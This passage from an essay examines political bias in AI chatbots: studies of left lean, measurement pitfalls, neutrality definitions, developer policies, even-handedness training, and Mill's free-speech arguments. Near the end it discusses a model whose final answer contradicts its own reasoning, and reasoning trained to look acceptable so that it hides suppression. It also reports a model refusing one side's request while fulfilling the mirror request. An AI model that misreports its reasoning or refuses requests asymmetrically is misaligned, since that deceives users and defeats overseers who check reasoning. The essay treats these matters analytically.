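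The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for xAI's Grok 4.3. It was 50% even for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, giving both sides in 93% of its answers. Taken at face value, these results support the defenders, since someone who distrusted ChatGPT and switched to DeepSeek would have heard mostly the same side. However, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) says OpenAI had reported a 30% reduction in bias with GPT-5.

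However, much of the result is explained by the Post's instructions, which told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, published on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that removed these constraints one after another. The last step also dropped questions about fringe positions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. It kept only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one.

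| Test conditions | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Replication without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Replication without any of the instructions | 34% | 9% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

A model limited to 30 words on the death penalty can fit roughly one argument, so the Post mostly measured which argument the model gave first. That is still informative, because many people ask for short answers, but it is poor evidence that a model conceals the other side.

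Some left lean remained after these changes. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, graded the replies by which side they favored overall. They rated 67% of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of center, though only 11% solidly left. They rated 81% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers even-handed and nearly all the rest center-left. The graders came from the same two companies as the tested models and might place the center where those models do. Their grades agreed closely with each other and with spot checks by hand, but those checks could not rule out a bias common to all of them.

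### Forced choices and open questions

Many earlier studies gave models a questionnaire and made them agree or disagree with each statement. This can make a small lean look very large. For example, a model might be 55% likely to give the left-leaning answer to each of twenty statements and 45% likely to give the other. If the tester records only the more likely answer to each, the model scores 20 out of 20 for the left. If the tester samples many answers and averages them on a scale from −1 to 1, with the left at 1, the model scores about 0.1. The same model may respond to an open question by setting out both cases and stating no preference.

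Open questions can produce the opposite error by missing a lean. A model could always describe both sides fairly and still pick the left-leaning policy every time someone made it choose. That lean would matter to a user who asked which of two ballot measures to support. A forced choice shows which way a model leans when it can't hedge, while an open question shows what a reader would usually see.

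*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently models stick to their forced choices. The researchers asked nine models about 24 issues, mostly international disputes, and often supplied the permitted answers, such as "Russia" or "Ukraine". The models nearly always took a side. The researchers then added arguments for the opposite side or for both, reversed the question's framing, or translated it. The stance stayed the same through every change in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, or 55%. Translation had the most effect, and in disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the question was in. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues, and the much smaller Mistral-7B changed its stance on 19.

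Roughly half of these stances therefore depended on how the researchers asked. In *Beyond partisan leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that studies may create some of the bias they measure when they have a model play a character or sort its answers into preset ideological types. A single percentage for how left-wing a chatbot is means little without the prompt that produced it.

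### Leaning from public opinion and leaning from the evidence

Any measurement of political lean also needs a center. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) compared ChatGPT with the average American and found what it called a concerning misalignment of values. The average American is a fair standard for values. If most Americans think murderers deserve to die and a chatbot always argues that they don't, the chatbot is giving a minority view on a question that no experiment can settle.

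Public opinion is a bad standard for facts. Whether executions deter murder is a question about evidence, and a model that matched the public on it would be right only when the public was. Public opinion also changes. The LessWrong post notes that most Republicans used to cite the evidence against tariffs, so a model that repeats that evidence now counts as left-leaning although neither the evidence nor the model has changed. The same post cites a 2024 study in which Fulay and colleagues trained reward models (which score a chatbot's answers during post-training) only to prefer truthful statements, and the models still showed a modest left lean.

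The order imposes both standards. Its truth-seeking principle requires a model to follow the evidence, while a test of its neutrality principle will in practice probably compare the model's answers with the positions of the two parties. On tariffs or vaccines, a developer may be able to meet only one standard. Mill would have chosen evidence, since he thought whole ages had held opinions that later ages found absurd. But a model should still give the minority's arguments, which Mill most wanted people to hear.

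### Where the lean comes from

The mandate can remove a dogma only if somebody built it in. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and two colleagues (2025) looked for the source in the training text. They sampled about 1.4 million documents from six datasets behind three openly documented models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and had LLMs classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

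Most of the text had no political slant. In the pre-training data, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. In the two post-training datasets, both from OLMo 3, political documents were rarer, but the ratios were higher, at 4.5 and 6.3 to 1. The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher.

The team also compared the datasets' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' positions. They used 239 statements from European voting guides and collected 2,160 answers to each. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The base version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as the finished model.

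Ceron and colleagues stress that a correlation can't show that changing the data would change the model. The pre-training datasets were also even more similar to one another (0.96) than to the models, so almost any of them would have matched almost any of the models fairly well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their training data, so nobody outside can repeat the analysis on the chatbots that most people use.

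Still, this counts against Andreessen's claim that the companies built in the lean on purpose. A good part of the lean seems to come from text that nobody chose for its politics, and the order's ban on intentionally encoded judgments does not cover that part. Arya also suggests that a lean can be unintentional, since its developer wanted a conservative model but got one that, in the Post's test, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

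Post-training may also add to the lean unintentionally. The LessWrong post suggests that companies work hardest to stop racist output because it embarrasses them most. Racist rants often appear alongside ordinary conservative opinions on the web, so a model trained to avoid the rants may learn to avoid the opinions too. The post doesn't test this, but if it is right, it would be a good example of what Mill feared, because a developer who silenced opinions that nearly everyone rejects would also have discouraged some that millions of people hold.

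Some evidence suggests that developers have slanted chatbots deliberately, in some cases to the right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which tested seven chatbots, concludes that they have historically skewed liberal, "sometimes deliberately so". In the Post's test, Grok leaned left on many subjects but gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, a subject on which its owner, Elon Musk, has strong public views. The Decoder took this as a sign that somebody had intervened on that topic.

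### Naming one ideology

Critics reply that the order replaces one authority's dogma with another's. DEI is the only ideology it names, and its three examples of bad AI output all lean left. Trump signed it in the same month that Grok posted antisemitic tirades. xAI blamed outdated code, including an instruction not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". That instruction is arguably the clearest case of a developer building an attitude into its model on purpose, but the order doesn't include it among its examples. Jim Secreto, a former Biden administration official, told the Associated Press that the order used state power against "what it sees as disfavored viewpoints", although he called its method softer than China's.

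A defender can answer that the order's wording, "dogmas *such as* DEI", covers every ideology and names DEI only because it was behind the scandals of the time. Vought's memo left the example out, and the rule still worked. A defender can also draw on Rufo's argument to answer that if somebody has to choose a model's values, an elected government choosing for its own offices is at least accountable to voters, unlike a company's safety team.

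The first answer is less convincing because the order's definition of DEI also takes a side on disputed questions such as unconscious bias. Rufo's argument also creates a problem for his own side, because if every model must have some set of values, no model can be neutral and the government is choosing the values it prefers. He nearly says this when he writes that the order supports models "aligned with America's national interests", which is a different aim from truth. He also expected federal contracts to "profoundly influence the future of artificial intelligence", so he had more in mind than the government's own offices.

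Rufo and Chilson seem to defend different rules. Suppose a vendor publishes a system prompt instructing its model to treat systemic racism as a leading explanation of the racial wealth gap. On Chilson's reading, the vendor has complied, because users can find the judgment and allow for it. On Rufo's reading, the government should buy from another vendor, because the order excludes models that incorporate such concepts. Mill could have supported Chilson's rule, which keeps the argument visible, whereas Rufo's would remove it because an official thinks it is wrong.

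## The view that models should present every side and take none

A developer can train a model not to give verdicts on disputed political questions, even if Rufo is right that every model has to reflect somebody's values. Under this policy of reticence, a person who asks whether her country should tax carbon emissions gets the main arguments on each side and decides for herself.

The usual argument for reticence is about scale. A newspaper columnist who endorses a carbon tax reaches readers who mostly know her politics and can turn to a columnist who disagrees. A popular chatbot would repeat the same endorsement to millions of people in private conversations, where no opponent can answer it. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) cites an experiment from early 2024 in which discussing politics with several LLMs made people of all political leanings more likely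 to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. The researchers had told the models only to discuss politics and include their "own subjective thoughts", not to persuade anyone. A one-point shift among 30 million voters would move 300,000 votes in the same direction.

Mill's fallibility argument supports reticence too. The developer may be wrong about carbon taxes, and if its model gives no verdict, fewer users will adopt its mistake. Reticence is still steering, since it makes a model less likely to state a conclusion. But it applies to verdicts both for and against the tax, and it leaves the arguments for both in the answer. Unlike Mill's censor, a reticent developer lets people hear the other side and decides only that the question is open.

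Few people ask a chatbot outright for a political verdict. Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations with Claude from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% asked for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked questions such as where candidates stood on an issue. A rule against endorsing candidates would change very few conversations. Most of a model's political influence probably comes from the facts and arguments it includes when someone asks about a policy, so a developer's rules have to cover those too.

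### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude, rightly, as "fair and trustworthy". By default, Claude should not volunteer political opinions, just as most professionals who deal with the public don't. It should give the best case for most viewpoints when asked, try to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones.

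Claude's honesty rules limit how far it can go in presenting every side and taking none. Askell and colleagues want it to sincerely assert only what it "believes to be true" and to match its confidence to the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with "official scientific or government bodies". Claude can honestly keep an opinion to itself, but they call deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and count them as a breach of honesty. They also list "selective emphasis" as a form of deception, so if Claude misled a user by leaving out the strongest objection to a carbon tax, it would break the honesty rules as well as the political ones.

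Claude is balanced by default, but a business that builds a product on Claude can turn this off, for example to offer one-sided material for debate practice. Users may not see that instruction, but they can at least look up what businesses may and may not tell Claude to do, because Anthropic publishes those rules.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, described in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". One of the spec's headings is "Seek the truth together". In a summary of the February 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that models should answer politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists that version's rules, including "Assume an objective point of view", "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" and "Do not lie". Users can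 override these user-level rules, for instance by asking for a one-sided speech. Another rule bars models from helping with the targeted manipulation of political views.

### Why complete neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* that no model could be completely neutral. A moderate answer is itself a political position, and refusing to answer helps whichever side is already stronger. The training text and the people who rate a model's answers are both sources of bias. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, one that is neutral on average can still slant a particular answer. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, since a developer's intentions are hard to discern and an answer's consequences are hard to predict.

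The philosopher Joseph Raz held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Fisher and colleagues follow him in proposing eight techniques for approximating it, which work at the level of a single output, one system's behavior toward all its users, or the whole ecosystem of models. Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, and none does well on all five.

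| Level | Technique | What the model or developer does | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | declines to answer | utility, user agency |
| Output | Avoidance | gives related information without answering | clarity, user agency |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | presents all reasonable views | safety, clarity |
| Output | Output transparency | answers and labels the answer's slant | safety, fairness |
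| System | Uniform neutrality | gives every kind of user much the same answer | user agency |
| System | Reflective neutrality | matches the model's leaning to the user's | safety, fairness |
| System | System transparency | discloses the model's overall slant | safety, fairness |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | keeps different models' answers varied | safety, clarity |

Avoidance shows how hard it is to approximate neutrality in a single output. A model asked what share of a budget should go to schools could reply that schools serve children aged 5 to 18, which is safe but nearly useless. If it replied that the current share is 30%, some readers would think it was endorsing 30%. Reasonable pluralism gives users much more information, but somebody has to define "reasonable". It can also produce what Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism", where a weak view looks as credible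 as a strong one.

At the system level, uniform neutrality means that a coal miner and a climate activist get roughly the same answer. Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, tested something close to this. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, and repeated each request 100 times, each time describing a different user from a set of invented people who represent the US population. Scores for how similar the facts were in meaning ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match, and xAI's Grok-4 scored highest. The benchmark doesn't check whether the facts are true, so a model that gave everyone the same falsehoods would score very well.

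The ecosystem technique allows individual models to favor a side, as long as different models favor different sides. Mill took a similar view of state schools, which he would accept as one experiment among many. Stray thinks the technique isn't enough, because people will pick the model that matches their views, and even a model built for one camp has to answer thousands of questions its designers never considered.

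### A definition based on the people in the dispute

Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, would judge an answer by surveying the people who disagree. Under his definition, "maximum equal approval", the best answer to a controversial question is the one that equal shares of each side would accept as fairly including their view, with those shares as large as possible. The survey would ask each person, "does it fairly represent your view, among others?", so people could approve of a text they disagree with. Stray took the idea from Wikipedia, whose neutrality policy aims for articles that all the main participants in a dispute can recognize as fair to them.

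Suppose one answer about gun policy satisfies 85% of gun control supporters and 25% of opponents, while another satisfies 55% of each. Under Stray's rule, the second answer is better than the first, and also better than a bland answer that satisfies only 15% of each group. Developers couldn't survey people about every answer, but Stray thinks they could train a model to predict how each side would respond and use the predictions in post-training.

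He considered and rejected two simpler definitions. A developer could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but it would have to withhold good arguments from anyone about to change her mind, and might even lie to her. A developer could also settle for accuracy, but a model can mislead people with only true statements by choosing which to include.

A weakness of Stray's own definition is that partisans may dislike good evidence. He concedes that better arguments for one side will probably make the other side unhappy. If an answer includes a study that refutes one side's main claim, that side's approval might fall from 50% to 20%, and the rule would then favor an answer without the study. Stray expects the answers with the most approval to be rigorous as long as the people in the dispute value accuracy. But he also cites the hostile media effect, the finding that people see even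 careful, balanced news as biased when a topic is controversial enough. They would probably see balanced chatbots as biased too.

### How developers measure even-handedness

Even-handedness means engaging equally with opposing political views and helping with each as willingly and as well as the other. A model can lean left when a tester forces it to choose and still be even-handed, just as a good debate coach can have political leanings and help both sides equally.

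Anthropic published a test of even-handedness in November 2025, while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, the order probably prompted such tests, although Anthropic didn't say so. The test uses pairs of prompts like those in Vought's memo, such as requests for one essay arguing that voter ID laws protect elections and another arguing that they keep eligible people from voting. A model does well if it helps both sides comparably, or declines both when the request is unacceptable.

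A second model grades the replies. According to AI News, Anthropic repeated the grading with other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, to check whether the results were reliable, and released its method, data and grading instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 97%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* that OpenAI's political bias evaluation scores single replies for five kinds of bias and doesn't compare how helpful a model is to opposite sides. OpenAI used this evaluation when it reported a 30% reduction in bias for GPT-5. Scoring single replies is a good way to catch a model that volunteers its opinions, but it could miss one that writes 800 vivid words for one side's speech and 300 dull words for the other's. Each speech might pass on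 its own, and the difference would show only when someone compared them.

Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's paired requests on newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 90%, while xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 53%. They also found that a model can score high on this test and still write very differently about each side.

### Training a model to be consistent

To measure that difference, Phan's team, mostly from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, made 50 pairs of topics with similar roles on the left and the right, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They had models argue for and against both topics in each pair. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique of certain laws and movements.

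They scored the replies in two ways. Sentiment consistency measures whether the model frames the two topics alike, without adding caveats or moral commentary to only one. Helpfulness consistency measures whether each reply does what the user asked. A model that hedges every reply will score well for sentiment and badly for helpfulness, and the reverse is true of a model that adopts the slant of every request.

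The team then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 500 prompts for each goal. On the helpfulness prompts, a judge model gave higher rewards for more substantive replies. On the sentiment prompts, the judge compared each reply with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer and placed it on a scale from 1 to 5. A reply at 3, midway between the samples, got the highest reward. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score instead of adding the two, so a balanced but useless reply got no reward.

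Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the sample answers and judged the replies during training. GPT-5.5 judged the final tests of sentiment and helpfulness, and other judges ranked the models in the same order. The table shows results for models that took all three tests.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
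| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The trained model beat every other model on all three measures, even though Anthropic's test prompts were quite different from the training prompts. Some of its other behavior also changed. Before training, its choices in hypothetical trade-offs implied that it valued the lives of every non-white group less than those of white people, and afterward its valuations were much closer to equal. Its policy preferences became more centrist.

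Instructing models to be even-handed was less effective than training them to be. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published system prompt on even-handedness, the replies became more balanced in framing but less helpful by about the same amount.

These results show that a developer can make a model far more symmetrical with little downside, at least on American topics and in single exchanges, but not that the symmetrical answers are more accurate. The training rewards the midpoint between two sample answers, and that midpoint depends on how strongly Gemini wrote each one, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. They also say the method is meant only for the contested gap between left and right, and that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus view. A paired test assumes that the two topics deserve similar treatment. If one of two presidents added far more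 to the national debt, an accurate critique of their budgets would be harsher on him, and the test might count the difference as bias.

### Where balance misleads

Whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming is a settled question. Fisher and colleagues mention a similar question as one that would be hard to classify with a fixed decision procedure. A model could answer with three accurate points for each side. The skeptical points might be that the climate changed long before there were people, that the Sun's output varies, and that volcanoes emit carbon dioxide. A reader who takes equal space as a sign of equal evidence would conclude that both answers are equally likely.

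But scientists have compared these explanations. The lower atmosphere has warmed while the upper atmosphere has cooled, which is what greenhouse gases should cause, whereas a brighter Sun would have warmed both. A better answer would say yes, mention the Sun as a serious alternative, and explain why the evidence counts against it. The reader would still get the objection, as Mill wanted, and would also learn how it was answered.

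A balanced answer can also mislead on a contested question. Stray asked a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, whether the war in Gaza was a genocide and selected three of its answers. One concluded that it was not, one concluded that it might be, and one gave arguments for both positions without a verdict. Stray thought the answer without a verdict was probably the best default, though he would want a survey to confirm it. But that answer ended by claiming that genocide is not "a standard or universally accepted term in international law". A 1948 treaty that more than 150 states have joined defines genocide, and the definition requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part.

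Much of the legal argument over Gaza is about whether Israel had that intent. Someone who read only the balanced answer could easily conclude that the two sides were using a vague word differently. The model could have stated the definition as fact, set out each side's evidence about intent, and still withheld a verdict. A larger model would be less likely to make this mistake. A test of balance might not catch it, because the error doesn't clearly favor either side.

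Reticence is therefore easiest to defend on the part of a question that remains open. In the carbon tax example, economists broadly agree that people use less of something when its price rises. They disagree about how much less, and voters disagree about how to weigh poorer households' fuel bills against harm to later generations. If a model treats all three points as matters of opinion, the user will not learn which of them the evidence can settle.

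### Diversity of ideas as the goal

In *ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas*, Jiawei Zhang (2024) argues that rules on chatbot output should not aim at truth. Nobody expects a single best product to take over a market for goods, and people value the freedom to choose by their own preferences. Zhang sees no reason to expect more from a market for ideas. Zhang also does not expect a model to find the truth by itself, because a model tends to repeat claims that are frequent in its training text, and the people who rate its answers have biases.

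Zhang draws on the legal scholar Joseph Blocher, who thinks free speech should promote knowledge, which requires a belief to be both true and supported by good reasons. For chatbots, this means training models to give competing views, each with sufficient justification, instead of converging on one answer or refusing more requests. A false statement could be acceptable if the reasons behind it were good enough.

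This view fits the fallibility argument well as advice to governments. An official who asks only that a model present several well-supported views doesn't have to decide which is correct, whereas one who enforces the truth-seeking principle in Executive Order 14319 sometimes has to.

But the official can't drop truth as a standard altogether. No answer can include every view, so somebody has to judge which justifications are sufficient, and a justification is valuable largely because it makes a belief more likely to be true. The comparison with goods is also weak, because a person who buys an uncomfortable chair finds out when she sits in it, while someone who picks up a false belief about a vaccine may never learn that it is false. Zhang partly allows for this by applying the argument to ideas and not to facts. With that limit, the argument is good advice on questions such as whether to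 tax carbon, though it would be bad advice on how much of a medicine to take.

Mill valued diversity of opinion mainly as a means of correcting errors, and he was glad when a question was settled. If diversity were itself the goal, society would lose something whenever a question was settled, even correctly.

### Whether this is Mill's remedy

A reticent model gives people the other side's arguments, which Mill thought most of them never properly heard. But he wanted them to hear those arguments from people who believed them, and a model writes both sides itself, usually in the same even tone. Mill thought very few people were impartial enough to combine opposing opinions correctly, and that everyone else had to rely on "the rough process of a struggle between combatants fighting under hostile banners". A developer that has its model summarize both sides is counting on the model to be as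 impartial as those few people.

The companies' own rules allow something closer to what Mill wanted. Claude should give the best case for most viewpoints on request, and OpenAI's models should present perspectives from any point of the spectrum, so a user can ask for the case a committed advocate of a carbon tax would make, and then for the case a committed opponent would make. She has to think to ask, though, and the low scores for sentiment consistency suggest that the models will argue some positions better than others.

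Mill also never asked speakers to keep their conclusions to themselves. If a model has weighed the evidence on a policy better than most people could, its conclusion is worth hearing, and as models improve, users lose more by not hearing it. The argument from scale favors withholding the conclusion, since people will also defer more to a model they know to be good. A developer could partly address both concerns by having the model give a conclusion only when a user asks for one, along with the strongest case against it.

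Whatever the policy, somebody has to decide which questions are contested. Askell and colleagues rely largely on Claude, whose judgment Anthropic shapes through training, to decide where a consensus exists. Fisher and colleagues take the word "reasonable" from the philosopher John Rawls, who left it vague on purpose. Stray would include positions that many people hold, or that have consequences for many people, and thinks a practical test could handle perhaps three to five groups. This rule is democratic, but it works badly for the cases that worried Mill most. Socrates had few supporters in Athens, so a model trained to select views by how many people hold them would probably have left his out.

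Stray would make an exception for users who hold a fringe belief themselves. A flat-earther should get the best arguments for a flat Earth along with the better ones for a round Earth, because leaving out his view would be disrespectful and give him less chance to change his mind. That seems right, although it conflicts with uniform neutrality, since two people would get different answers to the same question. It also gives a minority's arguments to people who already know them and not to those who disagree, who in Mill's view lose the most when an opinion is silenced. A developer could do more for those who disagree by publishing the questions on which its models treat one answer as settled, with the reasons, so that anyone could challenge an entry they thought was wrong.

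## The view that Mill's argument does not cover machines or gives way to harm

Critics of the mandate, its defenders and advocates of reticence can all draw on Mill, but only if his argument applies to chatbots. A skeptic could object that Mill wrote about authorities that stop people from speaking, whereas a developer that trains a model is designing a product. Mill also thought society may stop people from harming one another, so a developer could accept everything he wrote about silencing and still withhold a dangerous answer.

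### Whether steering silences anyone

A government that jails a pamphleteer for defending the monarchy silences a person who holds an opinion and wants others to hear it. The skeptic thinks that training a model never to defend the monarchy doesn't silence anyone in this way, because the model had no opinions or desires to begin with.

Brown's *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out several philosophers' arguments of this kind. Basl and Bowen hold that only a conscious being can fare well or badly, and that anything that can't has no claim to rights. Butlin and Viebahn argue that an LLM can't assert anything, because only a speaker whom others can sanction makes assertions. People don't punish a faulty thermometer when they stop trusting it, and losing trust is no worse for an LLM. Garvey, a legal scholar, objects that people too often speak without reflection, from unconscious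 emotion. Brown answers that people can still look back at their words and endorse or reject them, and that it is reasonable to doubt that an LLM can.

The most thorough legal version of this view is Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, argues that nobody with speech rights is communicating when a chatbot answers a question. In his account, the answer isn't the company's speech, because the company built the model to write about almost anything, including opinions its own staff would reject. He compares the company to a parent, who doesn't speak her child's words. The answer isn't the user's speech either, because she asked in order to get something she hadn't thought of. And the model has no constitutional rights. If he is right, a developer that steers a model away from certain conclusions isn't suppressing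 anyone's speech.

Mill's argument doesn't require an opinion to belong to anybody, because the loss he stressed falls on the audience, including later generations. He thought silencing an opinion would be only a private injury if the opinion were "a personal possession of no value except to the owner". A government that burned the last copies of a dead author's book would do the damage Mill described, even though it would silence no living person.

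The thermometer example also counts against the skeptic. Suppose a city's officials allowed only thermometers that stop at 35°C. This would silence no one, since thermometers hold no opinions. But residents could not find out how hot it was on days above that temperature, and a doctor who suspected the heat was killing her patients would have trouble showing it.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cautions that hearing a tree fall doesn't turn the crash into speech. Mill's argument, though, depends on whether the output contains something that could correct a mistake. If a model generates the objection that a drug trial left out the patients who quit because of side effects, the user can check this against the trial without knowing whether the model believes it.

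Mill's concern for later generations has a counterpart in AI training. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) describes a loop in which models produce text, users respond to it, and those responses become training data. If today's models leave out an argument, it may therefore appear less often in the text used to train later models.

### What American law gives the listener

Some American lawyers also base their case on the audience. Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, suggest that the First Amendment should protect AI output mainly because users have rights to listen and to speak. The precedent scholars debate most is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). The US government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Supreme Court held that Mandel, as a foreigner abroad, had no right to contest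 the refusal. It recognized that the academics had an interest in hearing him, but still ruled against them.

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, thinks they lost because immigration is a special area of law. His *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024) argues more generally that restrictions on AI can raise serious free speech issues when they affect human listeners and readers. Salib disagrees with him about the precedent. In an earlier immigration case, the government tried to deport a union organizer who was already in the country and so had speech rights, and the Court held it to a much stricter test. In a later case unrelated to immigration, California stopped journalists from interviewing particular prisoners face to face. The prisoners had no right to give such interviews, and the Court accepted the state's reason with little scrutiny. Salib concludes that where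 only the listener has rights, the government needs just a genuine and legitimate reason to interfere.

Aswad (2026) reports in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* that scholars remain divided over whether users' rights protect AI outputs. A speaker in Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* would reserve free speech for conscious human beings, even though computers can inform listeners.

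In Salib's account, only the listener's weak interest remains once the speaker has no rights, but for Mill that interest was the main thing at stake. A follower of Mill could therefore accept everything Salib says about American law and still give the listener's loss full weight. That doesn't settle which policy serves listeners best. Brown discusses the philosopher Marciel, who thinks citizens have an interest in being well informed and in their fellow citizens being well informed. Brown points out that one could use this view to argue either that governments should leave chatbots alone or that they should require chatbots to present contrasting answers.

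### The reasons that need a thinker

Part of Mill's chapter is about the thinker rather than the audience. He wrote that a thinker's first duty is "to follow his intellect to whatever conclusions it may lead". He also thought truth gains more from the errors of someone who studies a question and thinks for himself than from the true opinions of people who don't let themselves think. He pitied the scholar who spends his life trying to reconcile his reason with orthodoxy. These passages are about what fear does to a mind. If a model has no mind, a developer can't make it timid, and this part of Mill's case gives the model no claim to think freely.

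Whether models have minds is uncertain. Brown cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who thinks that nobody knows whether current AI systems are conscious and that this is unlikely to change soon. If a model turned out to be a thinker, Mill's concern for thinkers would give people a further reason not to steer it, while his concern for hearers would be unchanged.

Even if models are only tools, people have a practical reason to follow Mill's advice and let them reason freely, because restricting a model's reasoning can distort its answers to questions the developer never meant to influence. Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Suppose engineers use such a model to find out why a bridge collapsed, and its developer has trained it never to blame a certain supplier's steel. If the training affects only the published answer, the model can still consider the steel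 in its reasoning and use what it works out when the engineers ask which other bridges to inspect. If the training also affects the reasoning, the model may blame faulty welds instead, and the engineers will inspect the wrong bridges.

A different problem arises when a model's answer differs from its reasoning. Mill described people who keep their real convictions private and, in public, try to fit their conclusions to premises they have "internally renounced". A model that identified the steel as the cause in its reasoning and then told the engineers it was the welds would do something similar. It would serve the engineers better by openly refusing to name a cause.

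Outsiders can sometimes detect this kind of gap. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) used the written reasoning of the Chinese model DeepSeek to study what its final answers omitted or overemphasized. This method can reveal omissions that a user would miss, but only if the developer lets people see the reasoning and the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. A developer that trained the reasoning to look acceptable would make the method less reliable and would also make that training harder to detect.

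### Truth-seeking as something people do

Executive Order 14319 asks agencies to buy "truth-seeking" models, but perhaps only people can seek the truth. Cosmos Institute's essay *AI doesn’t seek truth, people do*, which draws heavily on Mill, argues that giving someone an answer, even a correct one, doesn't make an AI system truth-seeking. People seek the truth by testing their own convictions and arguing with one another.

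One could conclude that steering matters less than it seems, because users can still seek the truth themselves, as readers do in a library. A careful reader can learn more from a biased encyclopedia than a lazy reader would from a perfect one. The experiment on the $19 million offer to a city is consistent with this, since people who had thought about the question before they got an LLM showed less bias toward their own side. On this view, teaching people in school to question chatbots would do more good than any rule for developers.

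Habits matter, but even good ones don't reveal what is missing. Cosmos Institute recalls that in 1867 Mill, then a member of Parliament, proposed replacing "man" with "person" in a voting rights bill so that women could vote. He lost, but the debate made his opponents publicly defend their belief in women's "natural" incapacity.

If members of that Parliament had been able to consult an LLM trained to treat women's incapacity as settled, a diligent member might have asked for evidence and received accurate facts, such as that hardly any women had university degrees or practiced a profession. He would have needed the argument that law and custom had kept women out of both to see how little this proved. He could not have learned from the facts that the model was leaving this argument out. Cosmos Institute notes that the evidence about people's nature is tainted when a society denies them basic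 liberties.

Cosmos Institute also thinks design matters. It contrasts AI systems that turn truth into fixed doctrine with systems that let opinions compete. Its example of the first is automated content moderation, where a user can appeal a decision but can't challenge the policy behind it. Its example of the second is Community Notes on the social network X, where a note becomes more visible if people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful. Cosmos Institute admits that notes can be slow, don't cover every post, and may push outlandish positions aside. The last weakness would have bothered Mill, whose 1867 proposal to give women the vote seemed outlandish to many people.

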